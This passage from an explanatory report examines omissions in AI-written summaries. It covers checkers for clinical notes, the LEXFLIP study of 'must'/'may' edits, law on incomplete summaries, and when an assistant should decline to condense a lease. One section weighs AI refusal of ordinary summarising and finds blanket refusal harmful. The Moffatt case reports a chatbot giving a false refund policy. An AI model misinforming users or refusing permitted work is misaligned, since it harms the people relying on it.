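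More seriously, the rates may not apply to the notes in question. Fox and colleagues ran their checkers, with the same cutoffs, on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in their census. Of these notes, 87 had a verified omission and 174 had no verified error.

| Checker | Detection, test notes | False alarms, test notes | Detection, real products' notes | False alarms, real products' notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
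| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Every rate rose, mainly because each test note lacked at most one fact by design, while the scribes' notes were incomplete in many places. Some of the "false alarms" must be real omissions that the census's strict review had rejected, so the actual false alarm rates are lower than those in the table, but nobody knows by how much.

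If the single call flagged half of a clinic's notes, roughly what these rates imply for the notes in the census, the formula would put the share with an omission at 143% using the test rates and 14% using the rates from the scribes' notes. A share above 100% is impossible, so the mistake of using the test rates would be obvious. But if the call flagged 25% of the notes, the same unsuitable rates would give a believable 61%.

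With a new cutoff set on the scribes' notes, the single call detected 32.2% of omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. Those figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same notes they scored. At the original cutoff, false-alarm rates ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products. An organization that wants to adjust the cutoff should therefore measure both rates by having people mark a sample of its own texts against an item list, and repeat this whenever the scribe or the checker changes.

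### Searching a long record cheaply

A consultation produces about 40 facts to check, while a hospital stay can produce hundreds of sentences. Using a model to judge the importance of each sentence for every summary gets expensive. OmitEHR, the detector by Lin and colleagues, avoids most of that cost by learning in advance what clinicians consider important.

The researchers used notes from 5,000 hospital stays, totaling 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini labeled each sentence by whether the clinician's own summary of the stay reflected it. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to predict those labels. For a new stay, the small model ranks all the sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers the top 100. Any of these sentences missing from the summary count as suspected omissions.

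Checking a summary with OmitEHR takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model judge every sentence. OmitEHR also worked better when two clinicians judged 250 suspected omissions from each method without knowing which method had produced them.

| | OmitEHR | Language model judging every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects that at least one clinician confirmed | 141 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
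| Suspects that both clinicians confirmed | 71 of 250 | 17 of 250 |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR can still miss omissions, because the top 100 sentences included only about 52% of those that the labels marked as important. Many of the others may repeat the same facts, as hospital notes often do, but any that don't are never checked. The clinicians' review also included no decoys (sentences that the summary already covered or that didn't matter), so it can't show how readily they would have confirmed a wrong suggestion.

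For contracts, the obstacle would be the training data, because few organizations have thousands of leases with careful human summaries. A model trained on hurried summaries would learn to ignore whatever their authors had ignored.

EmbedKDECheck, which Oukelmoun and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns passages of the source and the summary into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then uses kernel density estimation, which estimates how densely points cluster, to find parts of the source with little or nothing from the summary nearby. Lin and colleagues note that this method is inexpensive to run but ignores clinical importance. It could therefore flag a missing conversation about parking as readily as a missing diagnosis.

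An automatic checker that measures how similar a summary is to its source could be a useful first pass over a long contract, where a whole missing schedule should produce a large difference. It would probably miss some smaller losses, such as a dropped "not", because the sentence is still about the same subject and so likely scores as similar to the original.

### When "must" becomes "may"

*LEXFLIP* (Baral, 2026) tested a range of scores that measure how close two texts are, using sentences from two Quebec statutes on car insurance and road safety. The sentences were given 373 small edits that change their legal effect, such as replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), dropping a negation, multiplying an amount by ten, or swapping the insurer with the insured. On average, the edited sentences still shared 93% of their wording with the originals.

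Baral then gave each scoring method three comparisons: the original sentence with itself, with the edited version, and with an unrelated sentence. The margin is the share of the method's range that the edit uses up:

margin = (identical − edited) / (identical − unrelated)

A margin near 0 means the method treats the edited law as the same law, and a margin of 1 means it treats the edited sentence as unrelated.

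| Method | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| LLM judge (DeepSeek) | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Shared words | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE, which compares embeddings | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore, which matches words by meaning | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |

The seven similarity scores in the study always ranked the identical sentence above the edited one, but only by margins of 0.022 to 0.039, so any practical cutoff would accept both.

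Entailment models do better because they estimate whether one sentence follows from another. The two-way version tests both directions and keeps the lower score. If the condensed sentence doesn't follow from the original, it may contain a hallucination, and if the original doesn't follow from the condensed sentence, something may be missing. For example, if "The tenant must not sublet" is condensed to "The tenant should avoid subletting", the original doesn't follow from the condensed version, so the second test would catch the loss of legal force.

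A customary check on such measures is that a sentence compared with itself should get the top score. Baral points out that this check would have ruled out the best performer, the entailment model, which gave identical sentences an average score of only 0.78.

The LLM judge's performance depended heavily on its instructions. It followed the rubric from the study of French insurance clauses, which takes off one point per error, so it gave the edited sentences an average of 6.69 out of 10. With a bare instruction instead of the list of error types, its margin rose to 0.687, about the same as entailment's. The judge also penalized lost duties more than invented ones. Turning a duty into an option lowered the score to 4.72, but turning an option into a duty left it at 8.02, even though changing "may end the lease" to "must end the lease" would matter to a tenant.

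In Baral's reanalysis of the insurance clauses, the law students' scores correlated more strongly with the difference in length between the two versions (0.64) than with any similarity or entailment score (0.48 at best). Yet length had the lowest margin of any measure tested, 0.011. A checker can therefore agree well with expert ratings and still barely detect a change from "must" to "may".

The entailment model may be less effective than its margin suggests. Baral notes that negations and opposites are common in the examples used to train such models, so it may have detected the edits because they resembled its training examples. The study also didn't include harmless rewordings for comparison, so it can't show whether the model would raise false alarms by flagging those too. No lawyers rated the edits, although few would dispute that "must" and "may" differ.

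The two-way test suits a clause rewritten in plain English, which should keep everything, but not a summary. A summary is supposed to leave things out, so its source will almost never follow from it. The test becomes useful again if the checker has a list of items and asks whether each one follows from the summary. Replacing one general question with many specific ones also helped the judges of clinical notes.

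### What people catch

People also miss omissions, but they don't seem to miss them more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues took their human comparison from published figures rather than running their own. In a 2025 study by Biro and others, doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing errors the researchers had planted. The doctors caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

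Other studies found higher rates on different tasks. In one, clinicians who could read the source document alongside the summary found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of the missing words in radiology reports, with a range of 42% to 92%. Missing words are easier to notice than missing facts because they often leave a sentence that reads oddly. Having the source probably explains part of the difference between the first two figures, since without it a reviewer can notice only that something they expected isn't there.

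The doctors' results for planted omissions were in the same range as those of the two fact-listing methods on test notes (24.6% and 36.9%), but the tasks and texts differed too much to rank the doctors against the methods. None of the studies of human reviewers that Fox and colleagues found covers facts that remain in the summary under a different heading.

Nobody seems to have varied how long reviewers have and counted the omissions they catch, which is the experiment that matters most for busy offices. The evidence from real work is indirect. The physicians at Davis left some of their AI scribe's notes unchanged, and asylum officials reported far fewer bad summaries than the specialists' checks would suggest, but neither observation isolates time pressure. A full check probably won't fit into a normal day, because comparing 38 facts with a note at ten seconds each takes more than six minutes,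 a lot to add to a ten-minute appointment.

A checker that names suspected omissions could reduce a reviewer's work to checking a few facts per note. Someone would still have to judge whether each suspected omission is real, and people disagree about that too. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians reviewed an automated judge's flags, and their agreement on which were genuine was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect.

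If a checker detects 36.9% of omissions and a doctor reading the same notes catches a third, together they would find about 58%. This assumes that the doctor reads unflagged notes as carefully as they would without the checker, and that the two don't tend to miss the same omissions. A doctor who has learned to trust the checker may sign unflagged notes without reading them, in which case the pair would find little more than the checker alone.

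## What does the law say about summaries that leave things out?

Checkers and human reviewers both miss omissions, so some incomplete summaries will reach people who rely on them. Legislators and courts had to deal with incomplete summaries long before language models existed, because employers, companies and lawyers were already shortening documents that few people would read in full. There doesn't seem to be a general law on summaries. The most detailed rules cover employee benefits, investments and evidence in court, and they treat omissions quite differently from one another.

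### Exceptions as prominent as benefits

In the US, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) requires pension and health plans to give their members a summary plan description. Wiedenbeck (2017), in *Reducing the Burden and Increasing the Effectiveness of Mandated Disclosures*, points out that the information has to be usable and correct. These aims conflict, because every exception the writer adds makes a summary more accurate but harder to read.

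A federal regulation on summaries of employee benefit plans, 29 CFR 2520.102-2, limits how far the writer can favor readability. According to the text on FindLaw, the writer must consider the members' education and the plan's complexity, which usually means cutting jargon and long sentences. But exceptions and limitations must not be "minimized, rendered obscure or otherwise made to appear unimportant". They must be at least as prominent as the benefits, including in their captions and type. They can go on a different page if the page number appears next to the benefit.

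If the same rule applied to leases, a summary could put "You can leave early on 60 days' notice" on page 1 and the arrears exception on page 6, as long as it included a reference to page 6 beside the right to leave and the exception wasn't in smaller print.

The regulation also prohibits a format that has the effect of failing to inform members, whatever the writer intended. This matters for AI-written summaries, because often nobody decided to leave the exception out.

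### A summary is not the plan

A member who has read only the summary of a pension plan may expect the plan to match it. In *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011), the US Supreme Court addressed what happens when the two differ.

In 1998, the insurer CIGNA replaced a pension based on salary and length of service with a lump sum that grew with annual contributions and interest. According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*, CIGNA told employees that the new plan was "an overall improvement in retirement benefits" but didn't explain the features that left some of them worse off. In a class action for 25,000 people, a district court found that CIGNA had broken ERISA's disclosure rules. The court rewrote the plan and ordered CIGNA to pay benefits under the rewritten terms.

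The district court had relied on a part of ERISA that lets members recover benefits due "under the terms of the plan". The US government argued that the terms of the summary were part of the plan, but the Supreme Court disagreed. According to the passage quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *CIGNA Wins Big in Supreme Court* (2011), summaries "provide communication with beneficiaries about the plan" but are not its terms. So members can't use this part of the law to claim a benefit just because the summary promises it or, by the same logic, to avoid an exclusion that the summary omits.

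But the U.S. Supreme Court also held in *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* that the employees could seek "other appropriate equitable relief" under another part of ERISA. This covers remedies that judges developed for cases where the ordinary rules would be unfair. They include reformation, which rewrites the document; estoppel, which holds people to what they led others to believe; and surcharge, which makes a trustee pay for a breach of duty. Justices Scalia and Thomas agreed that the summary was not the plan, but they considered the discussion of remedies unnecessary to the decision, which would mean it did not bind other courts.

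The case then went back to the lower courts. In *Amara v. CIGNA Corp* (2014), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York and Connecticut, upheld a new order rewriting the plan to match what CIGNA had told its employees. CIGNA objected that a summary can't change a plan it isn't part of. According to PLANADVISER's *2nd Circuit Agrees with Reformation of CIGNA Cash Balance Plan*, the court replied that the trial judge had treated CIGNA's communications as evidence of fraud, not as terms of the plan.

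*Amara* assumes that the summary and the plan are separate documents, but *CIGNA v. Amara* (2011), a commentary by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, notes that health plans typically use the summary as the plan document or incorporate it into one. Members could then presumably sue directly on the summary's terms. If a model dropped an exclusion when condensing a draft health plan, and the employer adopted the result as the plan, the omission could change what members are owed.

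### When the provisions are there but the result isn't

A summary can include the relevant provisions and still omit their combined effect, as in the Second Circuit's *Osberg v. Foot Locker, Inc.* (2017). In 1996 the retailer replaced its traditional pension with a cash balance plan, in which each worker has a notional account. To set the opening balance, Foot Locker took the value of the pension the worker had already earned, discounted it by 9% a year back from age 65, and made a further deduction for the chance that the worker would die before that age. The account then earned only 6% a year.

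Suppose a 45-year-old had earned a pension worth $100,000 at age 65. Leaving aside the deduction for early death, the opening balance would be

$100,000 / 1.09²⁰ ≈ $17,800

With 6% interest, it would grow to only about $57,200 by 65. The worker wouldn't lose the old pension, because the plan paid the greater of the old and new benefits. But the pension would stay frozen until credits for further work filled a gap of about $42,800. Benefits specialists call this freeze "wear-away".

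Foot Locker's summary described how the opening balance worked, gave the 9% rate in its definitions, and included the rule about the greater of the two benefits. It did not mention wear-away or that most workers' pensions would stop growing for a time. A reviewer who checked the summary against a list of the plan's provisions might have found very little missing. A list can catch this kind of omission only if it includes the combined effects of several provisions.

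Few readers could have worked out the effect. The former chief financial officer of the company's Woolworth division, who had asked for a personal calculation, testified to not realizing that the pension was frozen. Employees whose jobs included calculating pensions hadn't realized it either. The trial judge found that no employee had ever complained about wear-away, which fits the experiments in which people given half the arguments felt fully informed.

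The omission was deliberate. The head of the team that designed the change testified to an "affirmative decision" to keep the "bad news" out of the first announcement. The trial judge ordered Foot Locker to give workers the full value of their old pension plus the new credits, as they had reasonably expected. On appeal, the company contested only the remedy, arguing among other things that each worker should have to prove they were harmed by relying on its communications. The Second Circuit rejected its arguments. In a petition to the Supreme Court, Foot Locker put the potential cost at more than $250 million for 16,000 people.

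It is unclear how much these decisions would help members misled by an AI-written summary. An employer that published one without noticing a missing exclusion could still breach the disclosure rules. But CIGNA's members relied on evidence of fraud, and Foot Locker's managers had chosen to hide the freeze. Without evidence of similar conduct, members would probably find it harder to persuade a court to rewrite the plan.

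### Seven pages for investors

The European Union's Prospectus Regulation makes omissions unavoidable by limiting the length of summaries. A company that offers shares to the public may need a prospectus of up to 300 A4 pages, but the summary can normally have only seven. The summary can also include no more than 15 risk factors. A company with 40 material risks must leave out at least 25, and the regulation requires it to keep the most material ones.

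The full prospectus has to meet a different standard. The people responsible for it must declare that, to the best of their knowledge, it "makes no omission likely to affect its import".

The EU also bans cross-references from the summary to the rest of the prospectus, although American benefit plans can use page references to keep exceptions visible. A company could use a cross-reference to replace the description of an awkward risk with "see page 212", and many investors would never turn to that page. But the ban means that investors who want to know more about a risk have to find it in the prospectus themselves.

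Instead of cross-references, the summary must open with warnings that it is only an introduction, that investors should base any decision on the whole prospectus, and, where it applies, that they could lose all the money they invest. These warnings make clear that the summary is incomplete, but they do not identify the risks it leaves out.

A company can be liable for what its prospectus summary omits. Article 11 of the EU Prospectus Regulation generally rules out liability based on the summary alone, unless the summary is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent, or fails to provide key information. In both cases, the summary must have this fault "when read together with the other parts of the prospectus". An investor who read only the summary could therefore have a weak claim if the missing information was elsewhere in the prospectus. National law governs the rest of the claim, so the result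 may differ between countries.

The rules also depend on the reader. Bonds and similar securities need no summary if they trade only on a market restricted to professional investors, or if each unit costs at least €100,000.

### Letting the other side check

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 1006, lawyers in US federal courts can use a summary to prove the contents of records that are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The records must be admissible, but the lawyer doesn't have to introduce them. The lawyer must make the originals or duplicates available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place, and the judge can order the lawyer to bring them to court. These requirements come from the rule as amended in 2024, published in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*.

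The rule doesn't list required contents or limit length. Its main protection against omissions is that the opposing party can compare the summary with the records and has a strong incentive to do so. If a landlord's summary of 3,000 emails leaves out the 12 in which the tenant reported damp, the tenant's lawyer will look for them. Asylum claimants can't make this comparison because they can't see the summary of their interview. This is partly why the lawyers who advised Open Rights Group objected to the secrecy.

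This protection depends on keeping the source. If a clinic deletes its recordings once an AI scribe has drafted the notes, nobody can check the notes against what the patient said. The clinic could not use Rule 1006 to prove what the recordings contained, although the notes might still be admissible under other rules.

Access also helps a party much more if it has a lawyer and enough time. A tenant with neither gains little from the right to inspect 3,000 emails.

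### Silence and half-truths

US securities law distinguishes between leaving a subject out entirely and giving only part of the truth about it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil that was nearly 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were using less of its storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price dropped 41%.

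An investor, Moab Partners, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which makes it unlawful to omit a material fact that investors need "in order to make the statements made" not misleading. Moab argued that other regulations had required Macquarie to disclose the risk. The Supreme Court unanimously held that violating such a requirement wasn't enough, because the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is true as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification. In a pure omission, a company says nothing and the circumstances give its silence no special meaning.

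Suppose a company publishes an AI-written summary of its annual report. If the summary states that costs fell by 10% but leaves out that the company closed its largest factory, investors could call this a half-truth. Leaving out an upcoming regulation is a pure omission if nothing else in the summary becomes misleading as a result.

A heading can blur this distinction. If a list called "All material risks" omits the regulation, the heading itself is arguably a misleading statement. A list called "Some of the risks we face" gives investors weaker grounds to claim they were misled. According to Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split and Holds Pure Omissions Outside Reach*, the Court gave no guidance on what counts as a "statement made" or when a half-truth is misleading.

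The decision is also narrow. Another securities law creates liability when a registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public, omits a required fact. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce its disclosure rules even when investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b). The decision interprets the wording of one securities rule, so it doesn't determine whether a landlord or doctor is liable for an omission.

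### A chatbot's false answer

The best-known case about a company's liability for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), and it involved a false statement. A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already traveled. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

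Air Canada argued that the passenger could have found the correct policy on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. That reasoning would help anyone who relied on a company's summary when the full terms were one click away.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it can't simply be extended to omissions. But the passenger's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which covers misleading statements as well as false ones. If the chatbot had written "We offer reduced fares to bereaved customers" without saying that they must apply before traveling, the passenger might still have had a claim, though a weaker one. If the chatbot had not mentioned bereavement fares at all, the passenger would have had no statement to rely on.

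### What lawyers and judges are expected to check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), on lawyers' use of generative AI, uses contract summaries as an example. A lawyer who has a tool summarize many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all. The lawyer can first check the tool's summaries against a smaller set of the contracts and rely on the tool if those summaries are accurate.

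This is sensible, since a tool saves lawyers little time if they have to reread everything. But the opinion gives no sample size, and even a perfect result on a small sample is weak evidence about the rest of the contracts. The sample also needs to resemble those contracts. A lawyer who tested the tool on standard supply agreements wouldn't learn much about how it handles a contract with an unusual exclusion in its last schedule.

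Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in 2023, says AI can help them summarize large amounts of text but tells them to take care that the summary is accurate. The American opinion also uses the word "accurate", which may have misled the models tested on summaries of Korean judgments. A lawyer or judge who checks that every sentence in a summary is true has arguably followed the guidance but could still miss the precedent that decides the case.

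Courts have repeatedly penalized lawyers who cited cases that AI had made up. An opponent can expose a made-up case by looking up the citation, but can't catch an omitted exception that way.

### Malpractice and AI-written notes

Experts interviewed in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) say clinicians are responsible for errors in their notes whether or not AI drafted them. As of September 2026, no public malpractice cases were tied to AI scribes, but Bill Satterwhite, a practicing physician and attorney, cautioned that "that doesn't mean there are zero". Malpractice claims can take years to reach court, and many settle privately, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that the notes are safe.

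A malpractice claim usually requires proof that a clinician's care fell below an acceptable standard and that this injured the patient. An omission from a note can make both difficult to prove. Two AI scribes, for example, left out the pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. She would have no injury to claim for unless someone prescribed aspirin. If her doctor signed the note without adding the allergy and a colleague then prescribed aspirin, she could argue that the doctor's careless review caused her reaction. The doctor could reply that the colleague should have asked about allergies first. A court might hold either or both responsible, depending on the facts and the country.

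The patient would also have to show that the allergy came up in the appointment. A recording would settle that, but without one, the only record of the conversation might be the note that left out the allergy. Patients therefore have a reason to want clinics to keep recordings, and some clinics may have a reason to delete them.

Omissions are hard to catch even for careful reviewers, so it seems unfair to hold only the signing doctor responsible, especially if the hospital allows too little time for checking. The hospital's contract with the scribe's supplier would largely determine whether it could recover any of its costs from the supplier.

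### Who bears the loss?

Someone who reads only a summary of a binding document usually bears the initial loss if the summary leaves something out. Under English and US law, people who sign a contract are generally bound by it even if they didn't read it. Whether they can recover the loss from someone else depends mostly on who gave them the summary.

Suppose the landlord now claims rent for the remaining months from the tenant in arrears who moved out after reading a summary that left out the arrears exception.

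| Who supplied the summary | The tenant's position |
|---|---|
| The landlord's agent | The tenant may have a claim or a defense, because the summary made the right to leave sound unconditional. |
| The tenant's own lawyer | The tenant owes the landlord the rent but may be able to recover it from the lawyer for negligence. |
| A chatbot that the tenant used | The tenant owes the rent and probably has no claim against the landlord, who did nothing misleading. |

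These are general tendencies, and the result would depend on the facts and local law. A tenant whose landlord supplied the summary is in roughly the same position as the employees of CIGNA and Foot Locker, although a statute also entitled those employees to a proper summary.

The tenant who used a chatbot is in the weakest legal position. A claim against the chatbot's supplier would have to overcome any instruction in the terms of use to check its output, though consumer law may limit how far the supplier can rely on those terms. The tenant also had the lease and could have read it, which would count against them.

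The position is different when an organization condenses a request it has received. If a housing association's model omits a sentence about bare wires from a tenant's letter, the association can't pass the loss to the tenant, who did everything required. The association could try to recover its costs from the model's supplier, but compensation wouldn't undo any injury the wires caused.

Anyone claiming for a loss also has to prove what the summary contained. A letting agent's leaflet will usually still exist when the dispute begins, but a chatbot may word its answer differently each time. A tenant who didn't save the original answer may therefore be unable to show that it left out the arrears exception.

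## When should an assistant decline to condense, quote word for word, or say what it left out?

A tenant who acts on a chatbot's faulty summary will probably have to bear the loss, so a good response from the chatbot helps the tenant more than a later claim against anyone would. Besides simply shortening the lease or refusing, the chatbot can shorten it and say what it left out, copy the clauses whose exact words matter, or list every item. Each of these three options gives the tenant more to read than a plain summary, and an assistant that always chose the most cautious one would be little use for ordinary requests.

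### The case for refusing

When an assistant refuses to shorten a document, people know they still haven't read it, but they are less likely to notice when a summary omits something. A tenant whose lease summary leaves out the subletting ban, for example, has no reason to think anything is missing.

The stakes are also higher than with most texts. According to Baral, a summary that drops a qualifier from a news article leaves the reader mildly misinformed, but one that drops a qualifier from an insurance clause may leave the reader uninsured. Some of the people at risk never asked for a summary, such as the landlord with an unknown subtenant or the neighbor whose phone number ends up in someone else's file.

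Refusing to condense a lease helps if the tenant then reads it. But Sancheti and colleagues put the length of a full contract at 10 to 100 pages, and plenty of people sign contracts without reading them. A tenant who does that misses every exception in the lease, when a summary might have left out only one or two. Others will paste the lease into a less careful tool. Refusals are also hardest on people who read slowly, are working in a second language or can't afford a lawyer.

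The other problem with refusing is that whoever writes the summary instead will also leave things out. In the San Francisco comparison of hospital narratives, physicians omitted about half as much as GPT-4 Turbo did. So a hospital that banned the model would have avoided only about half of the omissions, and its doctors would have had more writing to do.

So always refusing to condense these documents would do more harm than good. Declining still makes sense when the source is so short that a summary saves almost nothing, or when the assistant has received only part of it. The hardest cases are those where someone will act on the summary without seeing the original, and the person affected can't correct it.

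### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to comply with limited requests to translate, paraphrase or summarize text that the user supplies, even if it contains sensitive material that the model wouldn't otherwise produce. The reasoning was that someone who already has a text can do little extra harm with a transformed version. In one example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for just the names, class years and phone numbers, and a refusal counts as a violation. (The directory also shows how an omission can be harmless, since the user chose which details to keep.)

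This reasoning is about users who might misuse a text, but with a lease the danger is that the user will rely on the shorter version. The rule's safeguard doesn't help with that either. It requires the model to use only material from the user's text and to add nothing disallowed, and a summary that leaves out the arrears exception meets both requirements.

Another rule in the same document comes closer to requiring a completeness statement, a note in a condensed text listing what it covers, what it leaves out and where the reader must consult the original. If a country's law forces a model to remove content, the model has to tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why. A completeness statement such as "this summary omits Schedule 3" would be easier to write, because the omitted content isn't secret.

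OpenAI also describes how ChatGPT can lose material without the user knowing. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the software shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material. The user may not know which parts the model can still use.

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on October 29, 2026, describes a reorganization around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty covers being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Unexplained refusals and silent omissions both fall short of human agency in this sense.

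Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new Spec with the old one and considers them similar in practice, so the older rules on transforming text are probably still a fair guide. According to passages quoted there, when a user may be about to make a mistake, the model can raise overlooked consequences but shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This suggests that if a tenant asks for five lines, the assistant should write five lines and mention the arrears exception, rather than refuse or send two pages. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases, which limits their use here because condensing produces many such cases.

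OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show pressure both to disclose limits and to cut caveats. In August 2026 the company added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Having received only 31 of a contract's 38 pages is such a limit. But in March 2026 OpenAI had updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut unnecessary caveats and, two weeks later, to use fewer phrases such as "If you want…". Most of what disappeared was surely clutter, but "If you want, I can list what I left out" combines a caveat with the discouraged phrase, so a model trained to avoid both might drop it too.

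The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should share relevant information by default. It counts false impressions that Claude deliberately creates through true statements or selective framing as deception. It also warns against needless caveats and against refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms. The ban on selective framing would cover a summary slanted on purpose, but most omissions are accidental and fall under the default of sharing relevant information.

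Models don't always follow such guidance. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about behavior and found inconsistencies of up to 20%. OpenAI has reported overall compliance with its Spec of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores cover everything from tone to dangerous requests, so they don't measure how often the models summarize honestly. But GPT-4o had the lowest score of the six models listed, and Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office uses it to summarize asylum interviews. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

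In practice, the organization that deploys a model has more say over omissions than either developer. The 2025 Spec told models to follow instructions, within limits, from businesses that build on them, and noted that users may not know about those instructions. A housing association could require a completeness statement on every summary. A letting agent could instead limit summaries to 100 words, and the tenants might never learn why theirs left so much out.

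### Five responses, from least to most cautious

| Response | What the reader gets | What can still go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | A shorter text | Anything, with no sign that it has gone |
| Summary with a completeness statement | A shorter text and a note on its gaps | Items the assistant overlooked |
| Summary with clauses quoted and linked | The same, plus the original wording of the clauses that matter most | Clauses the assistant didn't select, and definitions elsewhere |
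| Full item list | One line for each duty, right, deadline and exception | Items missing from the list, and the combined effect of several items |
| No shortening | The original, with help in using it | Whatever the reader doesn't get around to reading |

The better way to produce a completeness statement is to list the items in the source, write the summary, check the summary for each item separately, and build the statement from the missing items. If the model is only asked to end its summary with a note on what it left out, the note will contain only the omissions the model detects.

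The software should add details it can record with certainty, such as which pages the model received. It can also print every clause heading from the lease, marked "summarized", "quoted" or "left out". If the model omitted clause 16, its heading would still appear, because the software copied it from the lease. This would reveal a missing clause, but not a missing exception inside a clause that the summary mentions.

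A statement that a summary is complete, such as "This summary includes all your obligations," is false if a single duty is missing. A reader who believes the false statement will be worse off than one who received no statement.

Indirect evidence suggests that naming a gap helps. People notice missing information better when prompted to look for it, and two language models found more deleted lines once researchers had marked the gaps. None of this research tested a completeness statement on a contract, so it does not show how many tenants would read clause 16.

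Quoting clauses involves more than putting quotation marks around the model's output, since a model can misquote. A safer procedure has four steps:

1. The model identifies the clauses whose wording decides an outcome, such as those on deadlines, payments, bans and exceptions.
2. Software copies these clauses directly from the source, so the model never retypes them.
3. The software adds the definition of any defined term in them.
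4. Each quotation links to its place in the original.

Baral gives a good reason to copy a legal sentence instead of rewording it and then checking the result. Automatic measures barely register some changes to the sentence. The table shows how far the study's 13 measures moved, on average, as a fraction of their range when an edit changed what the law said. A perfect measure would be close to 1.

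| Change to the sentence | Average response |
|---|---|
| Dropping "not" | 0.333 |
| "Must" to "may" | 0.241 |
| "May" to "must" | 0.167 |
| "And" to "or", or the reverse | 0.069 |
| Swapping the insurer and the insured | 0.035 |

The measures responded least when an edit changed who owed the duty. They also barely responded to a switch between "and" and "or", which can decide whether a tenant has to meet both conditions or only one. Quoting a clause word for word avoids these changes, so nobody has to detect them. Baral concludes that a measure that can't distinguish "must" from "may" shouldn't decide whether a simplified clause is safe to publish. Such a measure can help rank clauses for a person to review.

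An assistant that copies clauses word for word can still choose the wrong ones. When Sancheti and colleagues limited summaries to 5% of a lease's sentences, their system scored 0.223 out of 1 for matching the lawyers' ranking, compared with 0.113 for a random choice. The score rose to 0.398 when the system was given correct labels for which sentences contained duties, rights and bans, so a good part of the error came from failing to recognize those sentences. Today's models should do considerably better than that 2023 system. The researchers strongly recommended that outside experts validate any such tool, and that still seems wise for the choice of clauses.

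The links mainly help readers catch false statements. They may also expose some omissions, because a tenant who opens clause 4 to check a quotation will see clause 5 below it.

A full item list suits someone who has to act on every part of a document. Sancheti and colleagues grouped lease provisions by what a party must, can and cannot do, a format they borrowed from a website that explains software licenses. But the lists are long, and a tenant who skims 40 lines may miss the important one. A list can also obscure how provisions work together, as a list of Foot Locker's pension terms would have done.

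An assistant that won't shorten a document can still help with it. OpenAI told models to suggest other ways of reaching the user's goal when they have to decline part of a request. For a lease, the assistant could explain a clause beside its original wording, add headings to the full text, or answer a narrower question, such as whether the tenant can leave in March.

### Do disclaimers reduce errors?

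Many chatbots display a standing note that they can make mistakes and users should check important information. Critics say such notes shift responsibility to the reader without improving the answers. They are right that a disclaimer can't restore an exception the summary left out, so it can reduce harm only by changing what the reader does.

A warning that appears on every summary doesn't help readers decide which ones to check. Suppose 29% of a hospital's notes have an omission, as in the earlier example of the single-call checker. If every note carries the same warning, a doctor who reads it still faces a 29% chance that any particular note is incomplete. The warning might at first inform a doctor who assumed that the notes were always complete, but repeating it would add nothing. If the warning appeared only on notes that the checker flagged, about 70% of the notes with a warning would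 have an omission, compared with 21% of the rest. A busy doctor would then have a reason to check the recordings for the flagged notes first.

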